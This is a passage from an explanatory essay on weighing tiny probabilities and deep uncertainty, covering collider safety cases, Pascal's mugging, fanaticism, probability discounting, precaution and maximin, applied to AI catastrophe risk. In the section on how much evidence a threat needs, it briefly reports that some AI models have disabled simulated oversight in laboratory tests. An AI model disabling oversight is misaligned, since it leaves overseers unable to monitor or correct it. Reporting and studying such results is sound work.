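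Giddings and Mangano then supposed that such black holes existed anyway, and considered the distance at which gravity would begin to behave normally despite the extra dimensions. If this distance was less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to grow dangerous than the solar system will last. If it was more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs, stars dense enough to trap even fast ones, but astronomers see white dwarfs that are over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together the two arguments cover every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, which made safety harder to show.

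CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reached the same conclusion, and added that measurements at RHIC had made strangelet production at the LHC look even less likely. Each new machine still needs its own analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, redid the black hole calculations for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

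Two opponents also sued in Hawaii in 2008 to stop the LHC, but a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was safe. A judge who did rule on safety would have found it hard to know how far to trust the experts' figures. Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is much larger than the figure itself.

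Having several arguments helps most when they do not share a weakness. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But if half of each argument's failures come from a mistaken assumption that they share, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 2,000. Giddings and Mangano's arguments benefit from relying on different things, since the age of a white dwarf does not depend on Hawking radiation.

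Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it settled the matter. Suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the case was flawed would have to be below about 0.15%. They did not think anyone had justified a figure that low. A defender of the LHC could reply that the flaws found in the earlier arguments had not overturned the conclusion, which suggests that a flawed safety case rarely means a real danger. This is some evidence, but from only a few cases.

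### When the argument predicts doom

Argument failure can also lower an estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone thinks it has a 30% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 0.5% otherwise. The overall estimate is

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0785, or about 7.9%.

Doubt has reduced the estimate by more than two-thirds, but it is still far from zero. Even if there were no other risk, this person would have to give the argument less than a 4% chance of being sound to get below 1%. Refuting an argument for doom or a proof of safety does not show that the opposite is true. Each doubt should also be counted only once. If the 25% comes from multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, it may already account for some of the reasoning being wrong.

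The fallback is the figure that applies if the argument fails, here 0.5%. It can matter more than the argument. The table shows the overall estimate for the 25% argument and for a reassuring argument that puts the risk at 0.38%, the median superforecaster's figure for extinction. Each argument has a 30% chance of being sound.

| Fallback | If the argument gives 25% | If the argument gives 0.38% |
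|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.9% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 7.1% |

The two arguments lead to estimates that differ by a factor of about 17 when the fallback is low, but only about two when it is 10%.

People who think of past predictions of doom will choose a low fallback probability, since none has come true, although nobody could have survived to see a prediction of extinction come true. Others may choose a high one because they think of AI as a technology more powerful than its makers. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel starts with a low probability and needs arguments to raise it. He observes that some worried people instead ask how the world would look different if AI was not going to kill everyone, as though the risk were high until evidence lowered it. A commenter on his post thought that a starting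 point of 50% might be reasonable for a technology this powerful. Garfinkel is not surprised that estimates of AI risk vary so much, since it is unclear how anyone should choose a starting point and the evidence is too weak to move people far from it.

### Why the least understood risks stay near the top

Garfinkel also suggests why people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. A few dangers sound plausible enough at first to deserve roughly a 10% credence that they are major threats to human survival. Researchers who could fully understand one of them would have about a 90% chance of ending up less worried. They can make progress on climate change because it has tested models, historical data and precise concepts such as temperature. For AI, they have to rely on abstract arguments, loose analogies and present-day systems that may differ greatly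 from future ones. Their worry about climate change therefore tends to fall, while their worry about AI stays at its initial level.

Suppose there are six such dangers, each with an independent 10% chance of being a major threat, and researchers can find out whether five of them are. The chance that all five turn out to be minor is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. The sixth will then top the list only because nobody could investigate it. The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, called AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book" in *The Precipice*.

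Garfinkel thinks it can still be rational to worry more about AI. Someone who cannot yet investigate a danger should keep the 10% estimate, because the danger could turn out to be much greater or much smaller than it looks. He compares the situation to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays. If a gambler learns from the manufacturer that the first never pays, it makes sense to play the second, even though it probably doesn't pay either. Similarly, people may be right to focus on AI now even if better-informed observers later think they worried too much. The argument is not meant for people who consider the existing case for AI catastrophe nearly decisive, since they do not think the risk is hard to assess.

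Another commenter objected that 10% is too high a starting point for anything that merely sounds as if it might be a huge threat. This person expected about 99% of such ideas to look implausible after more thought, with a remaining risk of at most 1%. Even if the other 1% were certain to kill everyone, the starting credence should be no more than

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, or about 2%.

Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible risks. He would start below 1% for the collapse of honeybee populations. But he thinks 10% might have been reasonable for someone in the 1960s or 1970s who first heard about overpopulation and saw how many experts took it seriously, even though it turned out not to be a major danger. The objector had already accepted that continued worry among people who had studied a risk could justify 10%, so the two mostly disagree about which few risks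 deserve the higher figure.

Neither number can go into the formula unchanged as the fallback for AI. Garfinkel's 10% applies to someone who has heard the rough case for a danger and knows that experts take it seriously. If that case is the argument that might fail, using 10% as the fallback would count it twice. The fallback should reflect only the reasons for worry that would remain without that argument.

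## Deciding how much a small probability should count

Someone who has allowed for flaws in the argument may be left with a very small number, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a new technology will kill everyone. For any one person that risk is slight. But eight billion people share it, so the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

By expected value, removing this risk is worth as much as preventing an accident that is certain to kill 8,000 people. People usually justify multiplying the probability by the number of deaths by considering many decisions together. Suppose a health service must choose 1,000 times between saving one person for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 200. It would save 1,000 people by always choosing the certain option and about 2,000 by always taking the chance.

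Few people object to this when the probabilities are moderate and the decisions are frequent. Disputes begin when an event will almost certainly never happen but has stakes so large that it dominates the calculation.

### What a government would pay

Government agencies routinely do this multiplication in monetary terms. The *value of a statistical life* is the total a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together would be expected to save one life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the value is $11.8 million, which was the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021. American agencies base such figures largely on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

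If a catastrophe had a 1% chance of killing all 330 million Americans, a policy that cut the risk to 0.9% would save 330,000 lives in expectation. At $11.8 million per life, that is worth about $3.9 trillion, not counting people abroad or future generations.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from published estimates that the next century carries a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic and a 5% chance of nuclear war. Together these imply that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They consider a package of measures, including vaccine research, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade.

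If the package reduces the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range. They also assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits ten years later, and they discount those benefits by 7% a year. Even then, the benefit is $646 billion. With assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

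The weakest number here is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package is worth $400 billion only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.06 points. They allot at most $10 billion to AI, and most of the rest to preventing pandemics. They can justify the pandemic spending without any speculative estimate, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century. The package could therefore be worth its cost even if its spending on AI was not.

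Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year. How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the coming decade. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

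If the risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. At 0.1% it falls to zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with widely varying assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1%, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore support very large spending on AI risk, but not when the probability is too small.

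Neither calculation depends on counting future generations. If we also counted Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives, even a very slight reduction in risk would justify an enormous expense. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it.

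### Pascal's mugging

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to bet on God. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a version without infinity in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill an enormous number of people unless the victim pays five dollars. The number Yudkowsky chose is far larger than 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on, with over seven trillion layers.

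The threat is almost certainly a lie, but the expected loss can still be large. A common rule for assigning probabilities gives simpler claims a higher starting probability, and a very short description can specify a huge number. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability of the claim shrinks. One reply is that paying might be just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel, just as the imagined dangers of dropping a pencil cancel those of holding on to it. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel exactly, because even a tiny difference between them would outweigh everything else.

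He said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he offered no solution. His practical worry was that an AI system built to maximise expected value might pay the mugger, whereas a person would dismiss him.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers and with Pascal as the victim. Pascal at first behaves sensibly. When the mugger offers to repay 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, Pascal answers that such a large repayment is much less likely than a small one. The mugger then claims magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is

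10<sup>18</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup> = 100 days,

and Pascal hands over the wallet. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to create it, relies on a similar threat.

Most people conclude that something has gone wrong in Pascal's reasoning. It is harder to say which step to give up.

### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the problem doesn't depend on muggers or on expected value. In their example, a dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

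| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | 50% |
| 2,302 | 10<sup>2,302</sup> | 10% |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Each trade looks like an improvement, since ten times as much life seems well worth a slightly smaller chance of getting it. But someone who accepts every trade gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

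Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive implications. They consider a series of trades, each of which makes a reward much larger but slightly less probable. Under a *reckless* theory, the whole series is worth making, so any sure good, however large, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of something much better. Philosophers also call this *fanaticism*. Under a *timid* theory, at least one trade is not worth making, because at some point no increase in the reward, however vast, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Under the third kind of theory, every single trade is worth making but the whole series is not. Preferences are then *intransitive*, meaning that someone can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

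Timidity follows, for example, if there is an upper limit to how good an outcome can be, because beyond some point ten times as many years adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas object to timidity with the example of a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first change to the raffle makes 99% of winning draws save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. Each later change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may have to rank this no higher than the original raffle, in which case it must reject at least one change that saves ten times as many people in 99% of winning draws and one fewer person in the rest.

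An upper limit on value also has the odd consequence that how much good an act does here would depend on how life has gone in distant galaxies. If the universe already contains enough happiness to be near the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

Intransitive preferences have their own well-known problem. If someone's preferences run in a circle, a trader can charge them a small fee for each exchange until they are back where they started, but poorer. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour this option either, but they largely leave discussion of it to other writers.

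### Why a philosopher might accept fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that recklessness is the least bad of these options, at least in moral decisions. In one of his examples, a donor can spend $2,000 either on malaria nets that will certainly save one life or on research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the far future. The research has a tiny chance, perhaps 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better.

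Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without simply assuming that people should maximise expected value. One of his arguments is a version of the series of trades. Another begins with the idea that doubling everything at stake should not change how options rank. If saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving two for certain should be better than a 90% chance of saving four. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this idea or accept that a tiny difference in probability can sometimes matter more than any difference in what is at stake.

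His most elaborate argument concerns events that nobody can change. Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a tiny chance of saving an enormous number. This person cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, but has no idea how well life went for people in the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation in South Asia. For any target total, saving the one life makes the difference only if everything else falls short by one life or less. The long shot, if it succeeds, makes the difference even if the shortfall is much larger. If the person's uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough, the long shot is more likely to reach the target, whatever the target is, and it is hard to deny that this makes it the better choice.

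But the same person knows that if archaeologists learned exactly how life went in the Indus Valley, the sure life would again seem at least as good, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks it deeply irrational to choose something while knowing that every possible discovery would remove the reason for choosing it. Fanatics avoid this because they prefer the long shot both before and after the research.

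The argument requires a particular kind of uncertainty about the past. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a related argument about ancient Egypt, which other philosophers have disputed. Even if all his arguments succeed, they show only that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, which some people will accept. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the devil's trades by suggesting that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to bad results, as they have done for most of history. That is a reasonable response to the devil's trades, but it gives less help to an official facing a one-in-a-million risk, who needs to know whether formal decision theory still works at that probability.

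### Ignoring the smallest chances

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea, named it *Nicolausian discounting*, and it is also called small-probability discounting. Unlike probability neglect, it is a deliberate rule with a threshold.

The rule has much in its favour, since it lets people refuse the mugger without changing their ordinary decisions. It also suits people with limited time, who cannot work out a probability for every remote possibility. Monton adds that people live only once. The health service in the earlier example can rely on averages because it chooses 1,000 times, but nobody lives long enough to expect a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance to come up. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people are choosing for themselves.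 He replies that moral decisions are about how the whole world goes, which depends on the choices of a great many people, so the averages apply again.

In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people who round small probabilities down to zero can still give priority to the far future. They would still count a 1% risk of extinction, for example, because it is well above any threshold designed to avoid Pascal's mugging.

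The rule's main difficulty is that the size of a probability depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and an analyst divides that risk into a thousand equally likely scenarios, each with its own cause, place and date. Each scenario has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is below the threshold of 1 in 10,000 that the French naturalist Buffon suggested in the 18th century. The rule therefore ignores every scenario, and so the whole 1% risk, although nothing in the world has changed. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no version of the approach can avoid this problem.

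The same thing happens when people divide time into shorter periods. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, so an average person's risk is about 1 in 8,000 per year but about 1 in 3 million per day. A person using Buffon's threshold would always wear a seat belt if they decided once a year, but never if they decided every morning.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix in which the decision-maker ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to the extreme ends, instead of checking each scenario separately. The thousand extinction scenarios are then grouped at the bad end with a combined probability of 1%, which is far too high to ignore. This answers the objection about sub-scenarios, but Beckstead and Thomas think it leads to an especially implausible form of timidity. It also leaves a sharp cutoff, so with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, a 0.009% risk of extinction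 would count for almost nothing, although it amounts to 720,000 expected deaths.

Other ways to repair the rule of ignoring small probabilities face a similar choice. In some lotteries, such as a draw with a million different prizes, every outcome is improbable, and nobody thinks they should all be ignored. The rule therefore needs a method for deciding which small probabilities to ignore. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that any such method will either allow fanatical verdicts, in which tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate decisions, or produce circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rule may still work as a rough way to screen out wild claims, provided that people first group together the scenarios that end in the same way.

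### Distrusting the estimate instead

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a different answer in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He kept the multiplication but questioned the numbers that people put into it. A rough estimate of how much good a project will do contains some error, and an extraordinarily high estimate is more likely than a modest one to be largely the result of error. He argued that people should therefore adjust the estimate towards their *prior*, which is what they would have expected of such a project before seeing the calculation, and adjust it further when the support for the estimate is weaker.

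A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the value of projects follows a bell curve around zero with a typical spread of 1, in whatever units people use to measure good done. Someone estimates that one project is worth *X*, with a typical error of *s*, and the errors also follow a bell curve. The best adjusted estimate is then

*X* / (1 + *s*<sup>2</sup>).

If the estimate is 10, the adjusted value is 5 when the typical error is 1, but only about 0.1 when the typical error is 10. For a wild guess, the typical error tends to be about as large as the guess, so a guess of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a guess of 10 to about 0.1, and a guess of 100 to about 0.01. This means that a mugger who promises more on the same weak evidence becomes less persuasive.

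The size of this adjustment depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. In this example, a project worth 100 has a probability of less than 1 in 10<sup>2,000</sup>. Real projects probably vary much more. The vaccine that eradicated smallpox did vastly more good than a typical medical project, and someone whose prior allows for such cases will shrink high estimates less. The adjustment should also raise a poorly supported estimate that a safety project is worthless, if the prior is higher. People disagree about the right prior for AI, as they do about the fallback probability when an argument fails.

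### Whether AI risk is a case of this kind

Critics sometimes call concern about AI a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky, who devised that thought experiment, rejects this use of it. In a 2009 post, he complained that people had begun to dismiss any argument with a large payoff as a Pascal's wager, when the original wager's flaw is its tiny and unsupported probability.

Most published estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny. A 1% chance is 100 trillion times greater than the chance Pascal gave that the mugger would keep his promise. It is also greater than the average American's chance of dying on the road in the next ten years, which is about 0.12% and enough to justify seat belts, airbags and speed limits. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 260. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.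 People ordinarily insure against probabilities of this size, and someone who completely rejects fanaticism can still want to act on them.

A 1% estimate still needs good support, since a mugger could also claim that a threat had a 1% chance of being real. Someone who has examined the case for AI catastrophe and puts the probability at one in a billion disagrees about the evidence, not about the value of insurance. The puzzles about tiny probabilities do apply to that person's estimate.

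A stronger objection applies even to people who accept a risk of 1% or 10%. Nobody can remove the whole risk, so a decision should depend on how much a particular action changes it, and for one person that change may be tiny. Suppose 10,000 researchers together lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. On average, each of them lowers it by one in a million. Now suppose a $1 billion programme lowers the risk from 1% to 0.99%. A donor who gives $1,000 of the total lowers it by one in ten billion. Anyone who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 would advise both the researcher and the donor not to contribute.

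In expected lives, neither contribution is negligible. The researcher saves 800 times ten, or 8,000, and the donor saves 0.8, at $1,250 per life. That is somewhat better than the malaria nets in Wilkinson's example, and it doesn't depend on future generations. Kosonen replies that discounters should consider what people achieve together. If all 10,000 researchers stay at home because each one's effect is too small to count, the risk stays at 10%. Voters face the same situation, since one vote almost never decides a national election but all the votes together always do. The mugger's offer is different, because it would probably still be worthless if a million people accepted it.

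Thinking about the group doesn't help if nobody knows whether it is doing any good. AI safety research, for example, might also help companies build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose the $1 billion programme has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit falls to a fiftieth of what it was, and the cost per life rises from $1,250 to $62,500. The malaria nets become a much better use of the money, even though the risk of extinction is still 1%. Karnofsky would also shrink an estimate like this, since a slight change in the 51% could remove or reverse the benefit.

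How much an action changes the risk also depends on who takes it. In the economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a single company that slows down achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. A company and a government that can bind the whole industry could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still have good reasons to decide differently about slowing down.

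## Choosing a policy when no probability can be trusted

Suppose a government must decide whether a company may release a powerful new AI system now or must wait a year for more testing. If the system is safe, releasing it now brings an extra year of benefits, worth 10 units. If it is dangerous, releasing it now causes a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm, whereas the company would find and fix the fault during a year of testing.

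| | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −1,000 |
| Delay a year | 0 | 0 |

If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, expected value favours delay when 1,000 × *p* is greater than 10 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 1%. But the officials may have no value of *p* they could defend to the company or the public.

*Deep uncertainty* means that nobody can defend a single probability, or that even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) illustrates the difference with an urn of 250 balls. A blue ball wins $1,000 and a green one loses $1,000, but the player doesn't know how many there are of each. A player's choice to draw a ball is therefore no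 evidence of the true odds. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years.

Some economists deny that such uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal how likely they think it is. Sunstein replies that one could infer probabilities in the same way from how his two Labradors react to cars and strange noises, and that the dogs may still face real uncertainty. Friedman's view still has some merit, because an official who goes by expected value and delays the system is acting as though the danger is above 1%, and it may be better for the official to admit this.

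### When officials can defend a range

Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare, because officials can usually defend at least a range. They can then use *breakeven analysis* to check whether the best decision is the same throughout the range. If they can say only that *p* lies between 2% and 30%, they should delay, because the whole range is above 1%. If the range runs from 0.1% to 30%, they can't use this method to decide.

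The breakeven point also depends on how well the precaution works. If a year of testing had a one-in-ten chance of fixing a dangerous system, delay would be worthwhile only when *p* was above about 9%.

Officials who cannot defend even a range of probabilities could use the *principle of insufficient reason*, which treats every outcome as equally likely. They would then assign a 50% chance that the system is dangerous, and delay would clearly be the better choice. Sunstein considers the rule arbitrary, since having no reason to favour one outcome is not evidence that the outcomes are equally likely. The result also depends on how the officials list the outcomes. If they split "safe" into "safe and very useful" and "safe and slightly useful", the chance of danger falls from a half to a third, even though they have learned nothing new about the system.

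Waiting for better data is another option. American guidance in force until 2023 allowed agencies to defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has drawbacks too. For the AI system, waiting could mean either choice. The system stays in the laboratory while the government waits if the company needs permission to release it, but otherwise the company releases it.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

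The *precautionary principle* is the idea that people should act against a serious threat before they have proof of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces it partly to past failures such as asbestos. By the time scientists had established that asbestos was linked to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

Versions of the principle differ in strength. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under this wording, the government could not refuse to delay the AI system merely because nobody had proved it dangerous. At the Wingspread Conference in 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes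 an activity. Under their version, the company would have to show that its system was safe.

The argument for this is strongest when the harm is permanent, since a safe system could still be released a year later, but a catastrophe might be impossible to undo. The company also knows most about the system and profits from releasing it, while the danger falls on people who never agreed to it. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, regulating is better than waiting until someone can quantify the costs and benefits.

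Placing the burden of proof on a company is of little use unless the policy also specifies how much proof is enough. No company can show that the risk is zero, and even physicists with well-tested theories made mistakes in their safety arguments for particle colliders. A standard that is too strict turns a one-year delay into a permanent ban, but a company can meet one that is too lax with a few favourable tests.

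### Choosing the least bad worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, the second option seems wiser. Choosing it follows the *maximin* rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the AI example, the worst outcome is −1,000 for release and 0 for delay, so delay is the maximin choice. The rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes, not their probabilities or exact values.

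Maximin, which considers only the worst outcome of each option, can lead to foolish choices. In one of Sunstein's examples, it would require banning a new technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. The rule also works badly when there are several dangers at once. A society that followed it might spend everything on one potential catastrophe of unknown probability and have nothing left to address a very serious harm with a 90% chance of occurring.

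Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, people care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, the risky option could end unacceptably, and the threat is realistic. A catastrophe from AI would clearly be unacceptable, but it is much less clear that people should care little about losing a year of benefits. If the system would speed up the search for cancer treatments, some patients would die because of the delay. Sunstein warns that officials who look only at worst cases may give up "miracles", improbable but enormous benefits. He also objects that the rule is close to trivial if it applies only when people give up almost nothing by taking precautions.

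In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but finds it attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst case is fairly likely. In the second, its probability is tiny, but it is so bad that its expected cost is still high. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precaution in both of these situations. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities at all.

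When no probability can be trusted, Sunstein's 2024 paper proposes roughly comparing what is at stake. Maximin makes most sense when one option has a far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution does not cause very large losses. A year's delay passes this test if the lost benefits are worth 10 units and the catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000. It may fail for someone who values the lost benefits at 500. Sunstein admits that no simple rule settles the hardest cases. But if a real catastrophe is possible and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, he considers strong protective measures reasonable even if they later prove excessive.

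*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends compromises between maximin and expected value, which give worst cases extra weight but still count other outcomes. A simple rule of this kind might give 10% of the weight to an option's worst outcome and 90% to its best. Releasing the AI system would then score 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −91, and delay would score 0. But someone has to choose the weight, and giving the worst outcome less than about 1% would favor release.

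### When delay has a worst case of its own

Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The largest regret from delay is 10, if the AI system proves safe, while the largest from release is 1,000, if it proves dangerous. Minimax regret therefore leads to delay, as maximin does.

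Maximin and minimax regret can disagree, as in the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding an iron compound might save the lake but would harm animals that drink from it. Hansson values the harm to the animals at −5 and the death of the lake at −12. Some scientists think only the iron will save the lake, some think it will recover anyway, and some think it will die anyway. With the iron, the worst case is a dead lake and harmed animals, or −17. Without it, the worst case is −12, so maximin recommends doing nothing. But doing nothing could lead to a regret of 7, if the iron would have saved the lake, while adding the iron could lead to a regret of at most 5. Minimax regret therefore recommends adding the iron, so advice to "be careful" could support either choice.

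For AI, the most important complication is that delay may also end in catastrophe. Suppose the company's system is safe and would help people defend themselves against a dangerous one that a careless rival will release within the year. Releasing now is then worth 10, and delaying is worth −1,000. If officials add this possibility to their list, both options have the same worst case, so maximin cannot choose between them. The largest regret is now 1,000 for release and 1,010 for delay, so minimax regret switches narrowly to release. Both rules depend heavily on which possibilities people think to include.

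In the Cato Institute's *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that the most serious problem with the precautionary principle is that, taken literally, it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Its defenders can reply that some worst cases have more evidence behind them than others, and that a government could deal with the rival by making every company wait. But comparing the evidence requires judging, at least roughly, which catastrophe is more likely.

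### How much evidence a threat needs

Without some minimum of evidence, any imagined disaster would justify precautions. One person might claim that releasing an AI system will provoke hidden aliens to destroy the Earth, and another that delaying it will. No experiment rules out either story, and an official who took both seriously could neither release the system nor delay it. Jeroen Hopster, who studies the precautionary principle in climate policy, notes that its scholars disagree about much but all seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility to justify precautions.

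The philosopher David Resnik tries to define this minimum without using probability. He asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. These might show, for instance, that the proposed mechanism fits what scientists already know or resembles something that has happened before. A threat can pass this test and still be very unlikely. Loss of control over AI has more support than the aliens, because some models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests. Sceptics can answer that evidence for individual steps does not make the full sequence realistic.

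Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability to be very low. A minimum standard of realism is necessary, but it brings a rough probability back into rules that people adopted to avoid using one.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a branch of mathematics called evidence theory to show how much evidence there is. Lohn imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank.

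A six-sided die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. A natural estimate of the chance that the next roll shows a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. Only one of all six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence in favour amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. Up to four sides could have a star, since only two are known to be blank, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the three hidden sides.

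Lohn applies the same method to AI by dividing an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*), which must add up to 1. Then

belief = *C*, plausibility = *C* + *I*, and probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

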